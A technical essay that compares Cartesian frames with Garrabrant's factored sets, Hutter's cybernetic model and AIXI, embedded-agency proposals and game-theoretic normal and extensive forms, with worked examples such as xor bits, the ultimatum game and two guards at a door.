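- *U* is before *V* if h(*U*) is contained in h(*V*), and strictly before *V* if h(*V*) also contains some factor that h(*U*) lacks.

The history of a square's colour contains two factors, its file and its rank, because we need both to work out whether the square is black or white. The history of the file contains only the file, so the file is strictly before the colour, even though neither occurs earlier in time.

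*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why this relation still deserves a temporal name. Suppose we learn the values of the factors one at a time, in any order. If *U* is before *V*, we will always be able to work out *U* by the time we can work out *V*.

This order still differs from the order on a clock. If we toss one coin on Monday and an independent one on Tuesday, neither result is before the other, because their histories have nothing in common. If we copy Monday's result into a notebook on Tuesday, the result and the copy have the same history, so each counts as before the other.

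### Two bits and their xor

The paper's first example shows how probabilities can reveal such an order. For illustration, let *X* and *Y* be independent bits with P(*X* = 1) = 0.3 and P(*Y* = 1) = 0.1. Let *Z* be *X* xor *Y*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| *X* | *Y* | *Z* | probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
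| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

So P(*Z* = 1) = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34.

Now suppose we know only the four worlds and their probabilities, and want to find out which bits are basic and which are derived. Any two of *X*, *Y* and *Z* determine the third, so each pair is a factorisation. A set of four elements has one other factorisation, with a single factor that separates all four worlds. Factors must be independent of each other, which we can test for each pair by comparing the probability that both bits are 1 with the product of their separate probabilities:

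| factors | product | actual probability that both are 1 | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* and *Y* | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.03 | fits |
| *X* and *Z* | 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 | 0.27 | ruled out |
| *Y* and *Z* | 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034 | 0.07 | ruled out |

The probabilities cannot rule out the factorisation with a single factor, because that factor has no others to be independent of. But this factorisation gives *X*, *Y* and *Z* the same history, which makes the independence of *X* and *Y* a coincidence. Garrabrant assumes that independence reflects orthogonality, which leaves only the factorisation into *X* and *Y*. In that factorisation, h(*X*) = {*X*}, h(*Y*) = {*Y*} and h(*Z*) = {*X*, *Y*}, so *X* and *Y* are both strictly before *Z*, and neither is before the other.

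The true process might contain factors that do not show up in the four worlds. For example, *X* could be the combined result of several hidden coin tosses. Garrabrant allows for this by defining a model as a factored set, which may be larger than the set of worlds, together with a function that gives a world for each of its elements. He proves that the order is the same in every model in which *X* and *Y* are orthogonal:

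1. *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, so h(*X*) is contained in the union of h(*Y*) and h(*Z*).
2. h(*X*) has nothing in common with h(*Y*), so h(*X*) is contained in h(*Z*).
3. By the same argument with *X* and *Y* exchanged, h(*Y*) is contained in h(*Z*).
4. *Y* is not constant, so h(*Y*) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(*Z*) but not in h(*X*), so *X* is strictly before *Z*.

### When independence is a coincidence

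The inference fails if *Y* is a fair coin. With P(*Y* = 1) = 0.5 and *X* unchanged, *Z* is 1 half the time whatever *X* is. *X* is then independent of both *Y* and *Z*, so the pair *X* and *Z* also passes the test, and we cannot tell whether *Y* or *Z* is the derived bit.

We also cannot treat both independences as orthogonality. The history of *X* would then share no factors with the histories of *Y* and *Z*. Because *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, the history of *X* would have to be empty, which is possible only if *X* is constant. Garrabrant lists this as a major obstacle to one use he had in mind, inferring an order among logical statements from their probabilities, because four equally likely cases would probably occur often there.

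A slight bias in *Y* removes the coincidence. If *Y* is 1 with probability 0.51, then *Z* is 1 with probability 0.51 when *X* is 0 and 0.49 when *X* is 1. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues use a 51 per cent coin to make the same point, but they bias the coin that corresponds to *X* instead of *Y*, which would leave *X* and *Z* independent. It would take thousands of observations to detect a difference as small as the one between 0.51 and 0.49.

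The main theorem of both papers states that two variables are orthogonal, given a third, if and only if they are independent given the third under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. The 2024 paper adds that if the independence still holds after every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities, it holds under all such distributions. So the method assumes that the actual probabilities do not happen to take special values, such as exactly one half.

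The phrase "given a third" requires a more careful definition of history, because learning something can link factors that were independent. If we toss two coins and learn only that they match, we can work out the second coin from the first. The history of the first coin, given that they match, therefore contains both coins.

The 2021 paper uses these conditional histories to order three bits in time. Suppose the first bit is independent of whether the first two bits match. Suppose also that the third bit depends on the first bit and on whether the first two match, but on neither once we know the second bit. Finally, suppose the second bit does not fully determine the third. Garrabrant proves that the first bit is then strictly before the second, and the second strictly before the third. One model that fits these assumptions has a hidden factor with three values, which sets the third bit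 to 0, sets it to 1, or makes it copy the second bit.

The same order can also mean that some concepts are more basic than others, with no passage of time involved. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Besides using number and colour, we could classify symbols as "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Number and colour are each before the bleen–grue distinction, just as *X* and *Y* are before *Z*. Garrabrant takes this as part of what makes number and colour better concepts.

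### Variables that determine one another

Pearl represents causes with a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run between variables and never form a loop. A test called d-separation uses the arrows to determine which variables are independent. *Factored Space Models* restates the theory of factored sets and argues that such graphs have trouble when some variables are exact functions of others.

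The paper's example is a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy measurement of the mean. Once we know the mean, the list gives no further information about the measurement, and once we know the list, the mean gives none either, because we can calculate it from the list. But the measurement does depend on the list and the mean taken together. Under the rules of d-separation, the first two facts would imply that the measurement is independent of both together, so no graph can represent all three facts. Factored sets can, because orthogonality does not obey the rule that gives this implication.

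Exact functions are common when one model contains several levels of detail, because a coarse description is a function of a finer one. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant told interviewer Daniel Filan that he had wanted for years to combine levels of detail with time, which he thought might remove the loops that appear when agents predict the results of their own choices.

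Filan described such a loop with a player of the board game Go. Her expectation of a certain result leads her to make a move, and the move leads to that result. The expectation is about the result, so if we also draw an arrow from the result to the expectation, we have a loop. Garrabrant proposed treating her expectation as a coarse version of what happens. A coarse description is never later than a finer one, because any factors that settle the finer one also settle the coarse one. The order could then be the coarse result, her move, and the full result, with no loop.

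Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, so an expectation is not really a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that a high-level model can often treat an approximate relation as exact, as we do when we assume that two calculators will give the same answer. The proposal also requires the history of the coarse result to be contained in the history of the move, since otherwise the result would not be before the move. This is demanding, because the result then cannot depend on any choice by her opponent that is independent of what she plays. The 2021 paper presents the idea as speculative.

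### Yosef and Zoe as a factored set

In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant judges that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to. He also explains that a factored set with two factors, together with a function that assigns a world to each element, is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent. If one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another, we can represent both with three factors: the subagent, the rest of the larger agent, and the environment.

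This connection helps explain why frames represent time poorly. With only two factors, there are four possible histories: neither factor, the agent alone, the environment alone, and both. In Yosef's original table, the first digit depends on Yosef alone, and the other two each depend on both people. The first digit is therefore strictly before the others, but the second and third are tied.

Using more factors removes the tie. *Factored Space Models* includes a recipe for turning a causal graph into factors, with one factor for a variable's reply to each combination of values its causes could take. In the example of the three digits, the first digit has one factor. The second has two, for Zoe's reply to 0 and her reply to 1. The third has four, for Yosef's reply to each way the first two digits could turn out. Each of these seven factors has two values. The histories of the three digits contain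 one, three and seven factors, and each history contains the one before it, so they put the digits in the right order.

The seven factors also reproduce the earlier tables. Yosef has five of them, which gives 2⁵ = 32 policies, and Zoe has two, which gives 2² = 4. Merging duplicates reduces this 32-by-4 table to the table of eight options by four environments. Externalising the first digit moves one factor from Yosef to the environment, leaving 2⁴ = 16 options and 2³ = 8 environments. The eight environments then merge into four.

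Even the two definitions of observing agree here. In a factored set, an agent observes an event if her choice doesn't affect whether it happens and, when it doesn't happen, doesn't affect anything she cares about. Yosef's reply to 01 meets both conditions for the event that the first two digits are 01, since it affects neither digit and matters only if they are 01. He observes the first two digits because he consists of four such replies, one for each possible pair.

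However, the factored set makes a stronger assumption than the frame, because it requires Yosef's first digit and his later replies to be probabilistically independent. A person who plans the whole number in advance may well choose them together. Merging his five factors into one would allow for this, but it would also tie the second and third digits together again.

Garrabrant did not know whether any procedure could always decide if a given order follows from a given list of independences. His theory also requires a finite set, although he hopes to extend it to continuous time. Infinite sets are a problem because there may be no smallest amount of information that determines an answer. For example, if a coin is tossed forever, no smallest set of tosses determines whether it comes up heads infinitely often, because leaving out any finite number of tosses does not change the answer.

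In the case of Yosef and Zoe, we built the order into the factors by deciding who could reply to whom. Probabilities alone do not determine it. The seven factors have seven adjustable probabilities, and a distribution over eight finished numbers also has seven, since the eight probabilities must add up to 1. By adjusting the factors, we can match any distribution, and factors that put the digits in a different order would match it equally well. Someone who sees only the finished numbers therefore cannot work out which digit came first, however many she sees.

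## Comparing frames with the cybernetic model

In the example of Yosef and Zoe, the order of the digits came from deciding who could reply to whom. The cybernetic model, a loop of percepts and actions, has this order built in.

### Histories, policies and values

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the cybernetic model as running in cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *a*ₖ and the environment returns a percept *x*ₖ. The percept consists of an observation *o*ₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. The history *h*ₖ is the record of all actions and percepts before cycle *k*.

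The agent follows a policy, π(*a* | *h*), which gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment is a conditional distribution, ν(*x* | *h*, *a*), which gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Both can depend on the whole history, so the environment can respond to something the agent did long ago. To find the probability of a complete history, we multiply:

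π(*a*₁) × ν(*x*₁ | *a*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *a*₁*x*₁) × ν(*x*₂ | *a*₁*x*₁, *a*₂) × …

The value of a policy is its total reward, averaged over histories according to these probabilities. Suppose the agent with the umbrella sees the sky before she leaves, and it rains with probability 0.3. She gets a reward of 1 for a sunny day without the umbrella, 0.7 for a rainy day with it, 0.5 for carrying it in the sun and 0 for getting wet. The policy "umbrella only if it rains" has the value 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91. Always carrying it has the value 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

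Policies and environments have nearly symmetric definitions without rewards, much as a frame and its dual do. Hutter points out that the reward breaks this symmetry. He wanted this because he expected people to be the environment eventually and to decide what counts as good.

### AIXI term by term

To calculate a value, we have to know the environment. AIXI is a rule for choosing actions without knowing it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule in one line:

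*a*ₖ = arg max_*a*ₖ Σ_*o*ₖ*r*ₖ … max_*a*ₘ Σ_*o*ₘ*r*ₘ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σ_*q* 2^−ℓ(*q*)

The last sum covers every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ. It is easiest to read the formula from right to left:

- Each *q* is a program that could be the environment. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the sequence of percepts that *q* returns for those actions. A program counts only if it reproduces all the percepts so far, together with the future percepts under consideration.
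- The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(*q*), and 2^−ℓ(*q*) is its weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.
- The bracket (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) is the total reward from now until cycle *m*, when the agent's life ends.
- Each Σ over percepts averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action. They alternate because the agent receives one percept before it chooses the next action.
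- The arg max at the front picks the action with the highest result.

Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and only two programs still fit its history. A three-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A five-bit program gives a reward of 2 for going right and 0 for going left. Going left scores 1 × 2⁻³ = 0.125 and going right scores 2 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.0625, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program gave a reward of 5 for going right, that action would score about 0.156, and AIXI would go right.

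AIXI learns only by discarding programs that don't match the history. No computer can run it exactly, although successive approximations converge on its choices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence. This measure is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. AIXI reaches the bound by definition because it maximises this measure.

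### Turning the loop into a table

Hutter also gives a deterministic version of the model, in which the policy *p* and the environment *q* are functions and each pair (*p*, *q*) produces exactly one history. This version is already a Cartesian frame, with policies as the options, the functions *q* as the environments, and complete histories as the possible worlds. Hutter doesn't draw the frame as a table, but two small cases show how the translation works.

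In the first case, the agent receives one percept, the weather, and then takes one action. The environment moves before the agent has acted, so the umbrella table has one column for each kind of weather and one row for each of the agent's four policies. Since Hutter's cycles begin with an action, we have to add an opening action with only one possible value and leave out the final percept.

Yosef acts, receives a percept, and then acts again. Translating this case gives the 8-by-4 table of his policies against Zoe's. Hutter's policies take only past percepts as input, because a policy already determines the agent's own past actions. Yosef therefore has eight policies from the start, rather than 32 that merge into eight.

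We can bring chance back by giving each column *q* a probability μ(*q*). Hutter allows μ to represent either real randomness or the agent's uncertainty about a fixed environment. The value of a policy is the average reward along its row, weighted by μ. We recover ν by adding up the probabilities of the columns that return a given percept.

We cannot always recover the columns from ν. Suppose Zoe writes each digit with probability 0.5, whatever Yosef wrote first. She might toss a coin and write the result, or toss a coin to decide whether to copy Yosef or write the opposite. The conditional distribution is the same in both cases, and so is the value of each of Yosef's policies. But the first case gives a table with the columns "writes 0" and "writes 1", while the second gives one with "copies" and "writes the opposite". The tables differ in whether Zoe would have written the same digit if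 Yosef had written the other one. A modeller who translates a random environment into a frame has to decide this, because the cybernetic model doesn't specify it.

### What the translation discards and what it adds

A bare frame has no probabilities or rewards, so we can't use it to calculate the 0.91 for the agent with the umbrella. It also drops the labels that mark which parts of a history are actions and which are percepts. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes much of the project as working out what we can still infer about time and information after deleting such labels.

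We can recover some of the lost structure. The four-row table shows that rain is observable even if we give the worlds in the table meaningless names. But not every percept is observable. If the agent learns that it is raining only after choosing whether to take the umbrella, rain is a percept in the cybernetic model. In the frame, she has only the two original rows, and rain is not observable because she cannot base her choice on it.

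The frame adds a way to compare different agents within one situation. If a robot has two motors whose controllers set them at the same time, each controller is a multiplicative subagent of the robot, as Nina is of the team that writes two digits.

The cybernetic model can also represent a single controller, but we have to set up a new loop in which the other controller belongs to the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure. An agent's "personal environment" combines the environment it shares with other agents and those agents' policies. Constructing it requires a policy for the other controller, or at least beliefs about that policy. The frame needs neither, because it has a column for everything the other controller might do.

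Frames can also separate an agent from its environment in ways that correspond to no physical channel. For example, we can treat whether the digits of a two-digit binary number match as an agent's choice. The cybernetic model can do this only if we first invent an action called "match" and redefine the environment to suit it.

### Moving the line inside the cybernetic model

Even without frames, we can usually draw the boundary between agent and environment in more than one place. Jiang lists standard quantities in reinforcement learning that change when we move this boundary, including the optimal policy and the reward it earns.

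Suppose, for illustration, that a game shows a coin in the corner of the screen, and a program shrinks the image so much that the coin disappears. The program then goes left, goes right or plays safe. The coin is fair, and the rewards are:

| | heads | tails | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| safe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| left if heads, right if tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |

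If we count the shrinking as part of the agent, its percept is the full image. There are 3 × 3 = 9 policies, and the optimal one follows the coin and earns 1. If we count the shrinking as part of the environment, the percept doesn't show the coin. Only three policies remain, and the optimal one takes the safe action and earns 0.8. The program is the same in both descriptions and cannot follow the coin in either.

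The expected reward of a given policy from the start of the game is the same wherever we draw the agent's boundary. Playing safe, for example, always earns 0.8. The optimal expected reward changes because we maximize over all functions of the percept, and a richer percept allows more functions. In terms of frames, the optimum is the best row of a larger table.

The difference matters if we train the program to imitate an expert. An expert who sees the coin goes left and right equally often. A program that copies these proportions without seeing the coin averages 0.5, although it could average 0.8. Jiang proves that demonstrations of an optimal policy can be useless to a learner with a poorer percept.

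His own small example has two equally likely situations, *A* and *B*. The only action gives a reward of 1 in *A* and 0 in *B*. The learner cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If we draw the line so that *A* and *B* count as one situation, the prediction is exactly right, because the average reward is 0.5. If we draw it so that they count as two, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each.

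This error is a simple case of the Bellman error, which is the difference between the value assigned to the current state and the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. There is no next state here, so the Bellman error is the error in the predicted reward. It is 0 with one line and 0.5 with the other.

A standard performance guarantee subtracts twice the square root of the average squared error from the best achievable reward, assuming for simplicity that the learner has unlimited data. Jiang gets these results:

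| | *A* and *B* as one situation | *A* and *B* as two situations |
|---|---|---|
| average squared error | 0 | 0.25 |
| guaranteed reward | 0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |
| actual reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantee of −0.5 is useless because no reward in the problem is below 0. Sutton and Barto had already constructed cases in which no amount of data is enough to learn the Bellman error. Jiang considers this obvious once we notice that the error depends on where the modeller drew the line between agent and environment, which ordinary data do not record.

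We could measure the error if we could return to the same situation many times, but we would have to decide what counts as the same. In a computer game, we could replay the same images and button presses, or copy the machine's entire memory. The copy would include the state of the random number generator, so everything that follows would be predictable.

Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0". We can describe any environment as deterministic by settling all the chance events at the start. An agent whose percept included that starting state would know every future coin toss, and the optimal policy for boundary 0 is the policy of such an agent. The columns of a translated frame also settle every chance event in advance, so we should not compare an ordinary agent with one who chooses the best row separately for each column.

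Jiang wants to keep results that depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. They rest on stronger assumptions, which make the mathematics easier. But his point counts against treating "the optimal policy" as a fact about a machine and its surroundings alone, because it also depends on the choice of boundary.

### When the agent is part of its world

Nothing in AIXI's environment can alter AIXI, just as nothing in Alexei's video game can alter Alexei. AIXI's formula includes a maximization for every future action, even after a history in which someone has destroyed the computer that was supposed to choose that action.

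AIXI also cannot contain an accurate model of itself, because its candidate environments are programs and no program can calculate what AIXI does. This is a problem if the environment contains a second AIXI or a person trying to predict the original AIXI.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tests the most direct repair, an agent called "joint AIXI". This agent treats actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that explain both, so its own actions become evidence about which world it is in.

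To illustrate, suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, a light always comes on and the agent presses a button with probability 0.9. In the other, the light never comes on and the agent presses with probability 0.1. The button isn't connected to the light. For ordinary AIXI, pressing the button is no evidence about the worlds, so the probability of light stays at 0.5. Joint AIXI, considering a press, calculates

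(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If light is rewarding, joint AIXI has a reason to press a button that does nothing. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning because it evaluates an action by what the action indicates as well as what it causes.

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this repair would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail in an environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the copying rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed positive number.

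The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because joint AIXI might never choose the actions that cause it. These actions follow a pattern that no program can compute, and the proof treats them as if an adversary had picked them. We can also partly fix the failure by rescaling the probabilities in the universal distribution, which can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open question.

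Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier proposal that gives both the agent and its candidate environments access to a "reflective oracle". The oracle puts agent and environment at the same level of difficulty, so an environment can contain another agent of the same kind. The main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. In a more radical proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions reveals much about intelligence.

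Meulemans and colleagues take the idea of an agent predicting its own actions much further. They replace environments with "universes", each describing the agent's behaviour together with everything else. The agent begins with beliefs about which universe it is in and updates them on both its percepts and its actions.

The agent's predictions become accurate only if it gives some probability to the true universe from the start. This is hard when two agents are learning about each other. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list of possibilities, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, and so perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a way of assigning probabilities, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that avoids this regress by covering universes whose agents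 use the same inductor.

They also prove that when an agent gives more weight to simpler universes, its beliefs about its own policy and about its environment are never completely independent. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. When such an agent faces an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, it can cooperate by reasoning that the copy will make the same choice.

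As with the two robots that run the same program, a frame that treats the copy as the environment includes cells in which the agent and its copy act differently. A distribution over universes can assign these combinations zero probability, but the universes still consist of alternating actions and percepts, so the modeller has already decided which events belong to the agent. These repairs let an agent reason about itself as part of the world, but they do not provide a way to compare different boundaries between agent and environment.

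### Adding internal states

Cartesian world models keep the line where it is and describe what happens on each side. They start from partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the environment has a state that the agent sees only in part. They then remove the rewards and give the agent an internal state of its own. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Decide: the agent's internal state determines its action.
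2. Execute: the action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state, possibly with some chance.
3. Observe: the new state and the action determine what the agent observes.
4. Orient: the observation and the old internal state determine the agent's next internal state.

The model specifies everything except the "decide" rule, which the agent chooses. The last component is the agent's preferences, which can apply to any of the four kinds of thing in the model. A paperclip maximizer has preferences about states of the environment, while a machine that only wants to twitch has preferences about its actions. We can recover an ordinary decision process by attaching its discounted rewards to the environment's states and the agent's actions. An agent could also care about which "decide" rule it follows, for example by preferring the rule that a human overseer would most approve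 of.

Internal states make it easy to represent limited memory. If Yosef forgets his first digit, his internal state before the last digit records only what Zoe wrote, so we do not have to construct the forgetful agent separately.

Embedded agents remain a problem for the cybernetic model. The internal state changes only through the "orient" step, so a blow to the head can affect the agent only if we treat it as an unusual observation. Changing the "decide" rule also leaves the other three steps unchanged, even if the environment contains a copy of the agent whose rule would change too.

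### When to use the cybernetic model

The cybernetic model is the better choice when engineers have already fixed the agent's inputs and outputs, as with a program that plays a video game through a screen and a controller. It is also better for working out how an agent should learn or which action has the highest expected reward, because it includes the necessary probabilities and rewards. Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

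The cybernetic model is also far more compact than a frame. With two actions, two percepts and ten cycles, an agent has 2¹⁰²³ policies, so the full frame would have more than 10³⁰⁷ rows, but there are only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete histories. If we know the environment, we can find the best policy by working backwards from the last cycle, averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions.

This calculation gives the best policy for the agent boundary we started with. Making it more accurate will not help us decide whether the image-shrinking program belongs to the agent, or whether two motor controllers are one agent or two. For each candidate boundary, we can write a small frame with a few rows to show what the agent could ensure and observe, then build the full loop for the one we choose.

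## Comparing frames with game-theoretic models

The cybernetic model gives one agent a fixed order of moves. Game theory allows any number of players and describes a game in two ways, as a tree of moves (the extensive form) and as a table of strategies (the normal form). A Cartesian frame looks like the table, but Garrabrant wants to find features in the frame, such as time and information, that are built into the tree.

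### Turning the ultimatum game into a table

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes the comparison using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose Ana has 10 coins and can offer Ben either a fair split of 5 each or an unfair one of 8 for her and 2 for him.

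The tree has one decision point for Ana and, after it, two for Ben, one for each offer. Decision points that a player cannot tell apart form one information set, and the player must follow the same rule at all of them. Ben sees the offer, so his two points are separate information sets. A strategy specifies a move for each information set, so Ana has two strategies and Ben has 2 × 2 = 4. Each path through the tree is a possible world, written as F or U for a fair or unfair offer, followed by A or R for accepted or rejected.

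| | accept both | accept only fair | accept only unfair | reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair offer | FA | FA | FR | FR |
| unfair offer | UA | UR | UA | UR |

To get the usual normal form, we replace each world with a pair of payoffs, Ana's first: FA becomes (5, 5), UA becomes (8, 2), and both FR and UR become (0, 0). The payoff pairs are coarser worlds, so using them can hide facts. In the table of worlds, Ben can observe whether the offer is fair, because his options include every combination of replies to the two offers. In the payoff table, he can observe only the empty set and the set of all three pairs, because an observable set must contain all or none of the results of each offer, and both offers can lead to (0, 0).

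If the worlds are too fine, the table also fails to show what Ben observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* describes a standard assumption that each combination of strategies produces a different outcome. Under that assumption, our table would have eight different entries, and Ben would need 4 × 4 = 16 strategies to observe the offer. The table shows his information only because each world, including FA, appears twice. *Games in Minkowski Spacetime* (2020) similarly notes that duplicate payoffs in a table can reveal that information passed between the players.

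### Whether the table is enough

Suppose Ben plans to accept only a fair split, and Ana offers one. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if Ana made the unfair offer, rejecting it as planned would cost Ben 2 coins. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium by requiring the strategies to be in equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. Since this definition refers to the tree, the table seems to leave out something important.

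*The normal form is not sufficient* sets out the traditional defence of the table (the normal form), which is that players might as well make complete plans at the start, simultaneously and independently. Relying on the tree (the extensive form) is also a problem, because, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, rewriting a tree in an apparently harmless way can change whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect.

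Two earlier examples show this kind of rewriting. When Nina and Tom each write a digit without seeing the other's, we can draw either of them as moving first. When Alice chooses between cooking and eating out before she picks a recipe or restaurant, we can instead draw one choice among all five options. Such changes can turn one tree into another if and only if both have the same reduced normal form, which is the table after merging each player's equivalent strategies. In *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019), Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni define equivalence between trees by a reduced table whose entries are paths instead of payoffs. Reducing the table this way is very close to removing duplicates from a frame. We can therefore recover at most a family of equivalent trees from a table, and we can't recover the order of Nina's and Tom's moves.

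### Finding information sets without the tree

Garrabrant describes much of his project as "trying to infer extensive-form games from normal-form games". Economists had tried this 27 years earlier. In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993) identified a property of information sets, strategic independence, that is preserved in the reduced normal form.

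In the notation of frames, let the player's options be *A* and the other players' combined strategies be *E*. Choose some of the rows, *A*′, and some of the columns, *E*′. The block *A*′ × *E*′ is a normal-form information set if, for every *a*₀ and *a*₁ in *A*′, there is an *a* in *A*′ such that

*a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e* for every *e* in *E*′, and *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e* for every other *e* in *E*

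This is the splice from Garrabrant's definition of an observable. The player can choose for the columns in *E*′ as if she knew that the others had picked one of them, without affecting what she does in the other columns. If a set of worlds is observable, the columns whose worlds belong to it, together with all the agent's rows, form such a block.

The converse fails, partly because the economists pick out columns while Garrabrant picks out worlds. In the payoff table for the ultimatum game, Ben observes nothing of interest, but his four strategies and Ana's unfair offer form a normal-form information set. Within that block, accepting gives him 2 and rejecting gives him 0. A player who reasons only within the block will drop the threat to reject the unfair offer, even though no other strategy does better against every offer, since the threat earns 5 against a fair one.

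*Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (Schipper 2023) works through a larger game in which comparing strategies within a block eliminates four of a player's six strategies, although none of the four is strictly dominated in the full table. So the table still contains enough information to reject Ben's threat. Swinkels and colleagues use these blocks to define counterparts of subgame perfection and related ideas without a game tree.

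The other difference is that the block can contain only some of the player's own rows. This helps with Yosef and Zoe's three-digit number, where Garrabrant had to externalise the first digit before Yosef could observe the second. The economists' condition works on the original table. One block consists of Yosef's four rows that start with 0 and the two columns in which Zoe then writes 0 ("writes 0" and "copies"). Yosef can end with 0 or 1 in these columns and, independently, with 0 or 1 in the other two. His four rows include all 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, so the block is an information set, and it matches the moment when he has seen 00. There are similar blocks for 01, 10 and 11.

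Garrabrant's method requires the modeller to specify which fact comes first, whereas the 1993 condition identifies Yosef's later information without that input. However, a block with a single row satisfies this condition automatically, just as a bystander counts as observing everything, so not every block that satisfies it corresponds to a real decision.

### Tables that no tree fits

Suppose, for illustration, that a door opens only if two guards both press their buttons, and we record only whether it opens:

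| | second guard presses | second guard does not |
|---|---|---|
| first guard presses | open | shut |
| first guard does not | shut | shut |

Each guard's choice matters only if the other presses, so each can decide as if they knew the other had pressed. In a game tree, one guard can see the other's choice before moving, but they cannot both do so, because each would have to move after the other.

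Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994), in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, say that a game tree represents a payoff table if, wherever the table lets a player choose as if they knew something about the others' strategies, the player in the tree really has that knowledge. They give an algorithm that builds a representation whenever one exists. The working paper, Mailath (1993), states that some tables have none. Choosing a tree can also introduce an asymmetry. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* describes a game that stays the same when its two players trade places, although the trees built from it have no symmetry that preserves the order of moves.

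Observables cannot form a circle like this. A fact is non-trivial if it holds in some cells of the table and fails in others. Suppose the agent observes a non-trivial fact *S* and the environment observes a non-trivial fact *T*. Each column then lies wholly inside or outside *S*, and each row wholly inside or outside *T*. Because the agent observes *S*, she has an option that matches a row inside *T* when *S* holds and a row outside *T* when it does not. That option's row is partly inside *T* and partly outside, which contradicts the environment's observing *T*. Therefore, at most one side of a frame can observe anything non-trivial. Garrabrant's stricter condition avoids the circle, but it also does not capture Ben's information in the payoff table.

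Merging duplicates creates another obstacle. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 can stop or continue again. The four possible endings are *w*₁ to *w*₄. Player 1 starts with four strategies, but the two that stop at once are duplicates, which leaves:

| | player 2 stops | player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
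| player 1 stops at once | *w*₁ | *w*₁ |
| player 1 continues, then stops | *w*₂ | *w*₃ |
| player 1 continues twice | *w*₂ | *w*₄ |

No tree has this as its unreduced table. Player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has two, so each decides only once, since two decisions would give a player at least four strategies. With four endings, the tree has room for only one decision point per player. If player 1 moves first, two of his three choices must end the game, making two rows constant, but only one is. If player 2 moves first, one of her two choices must end the game, making a column constant, but neither is.

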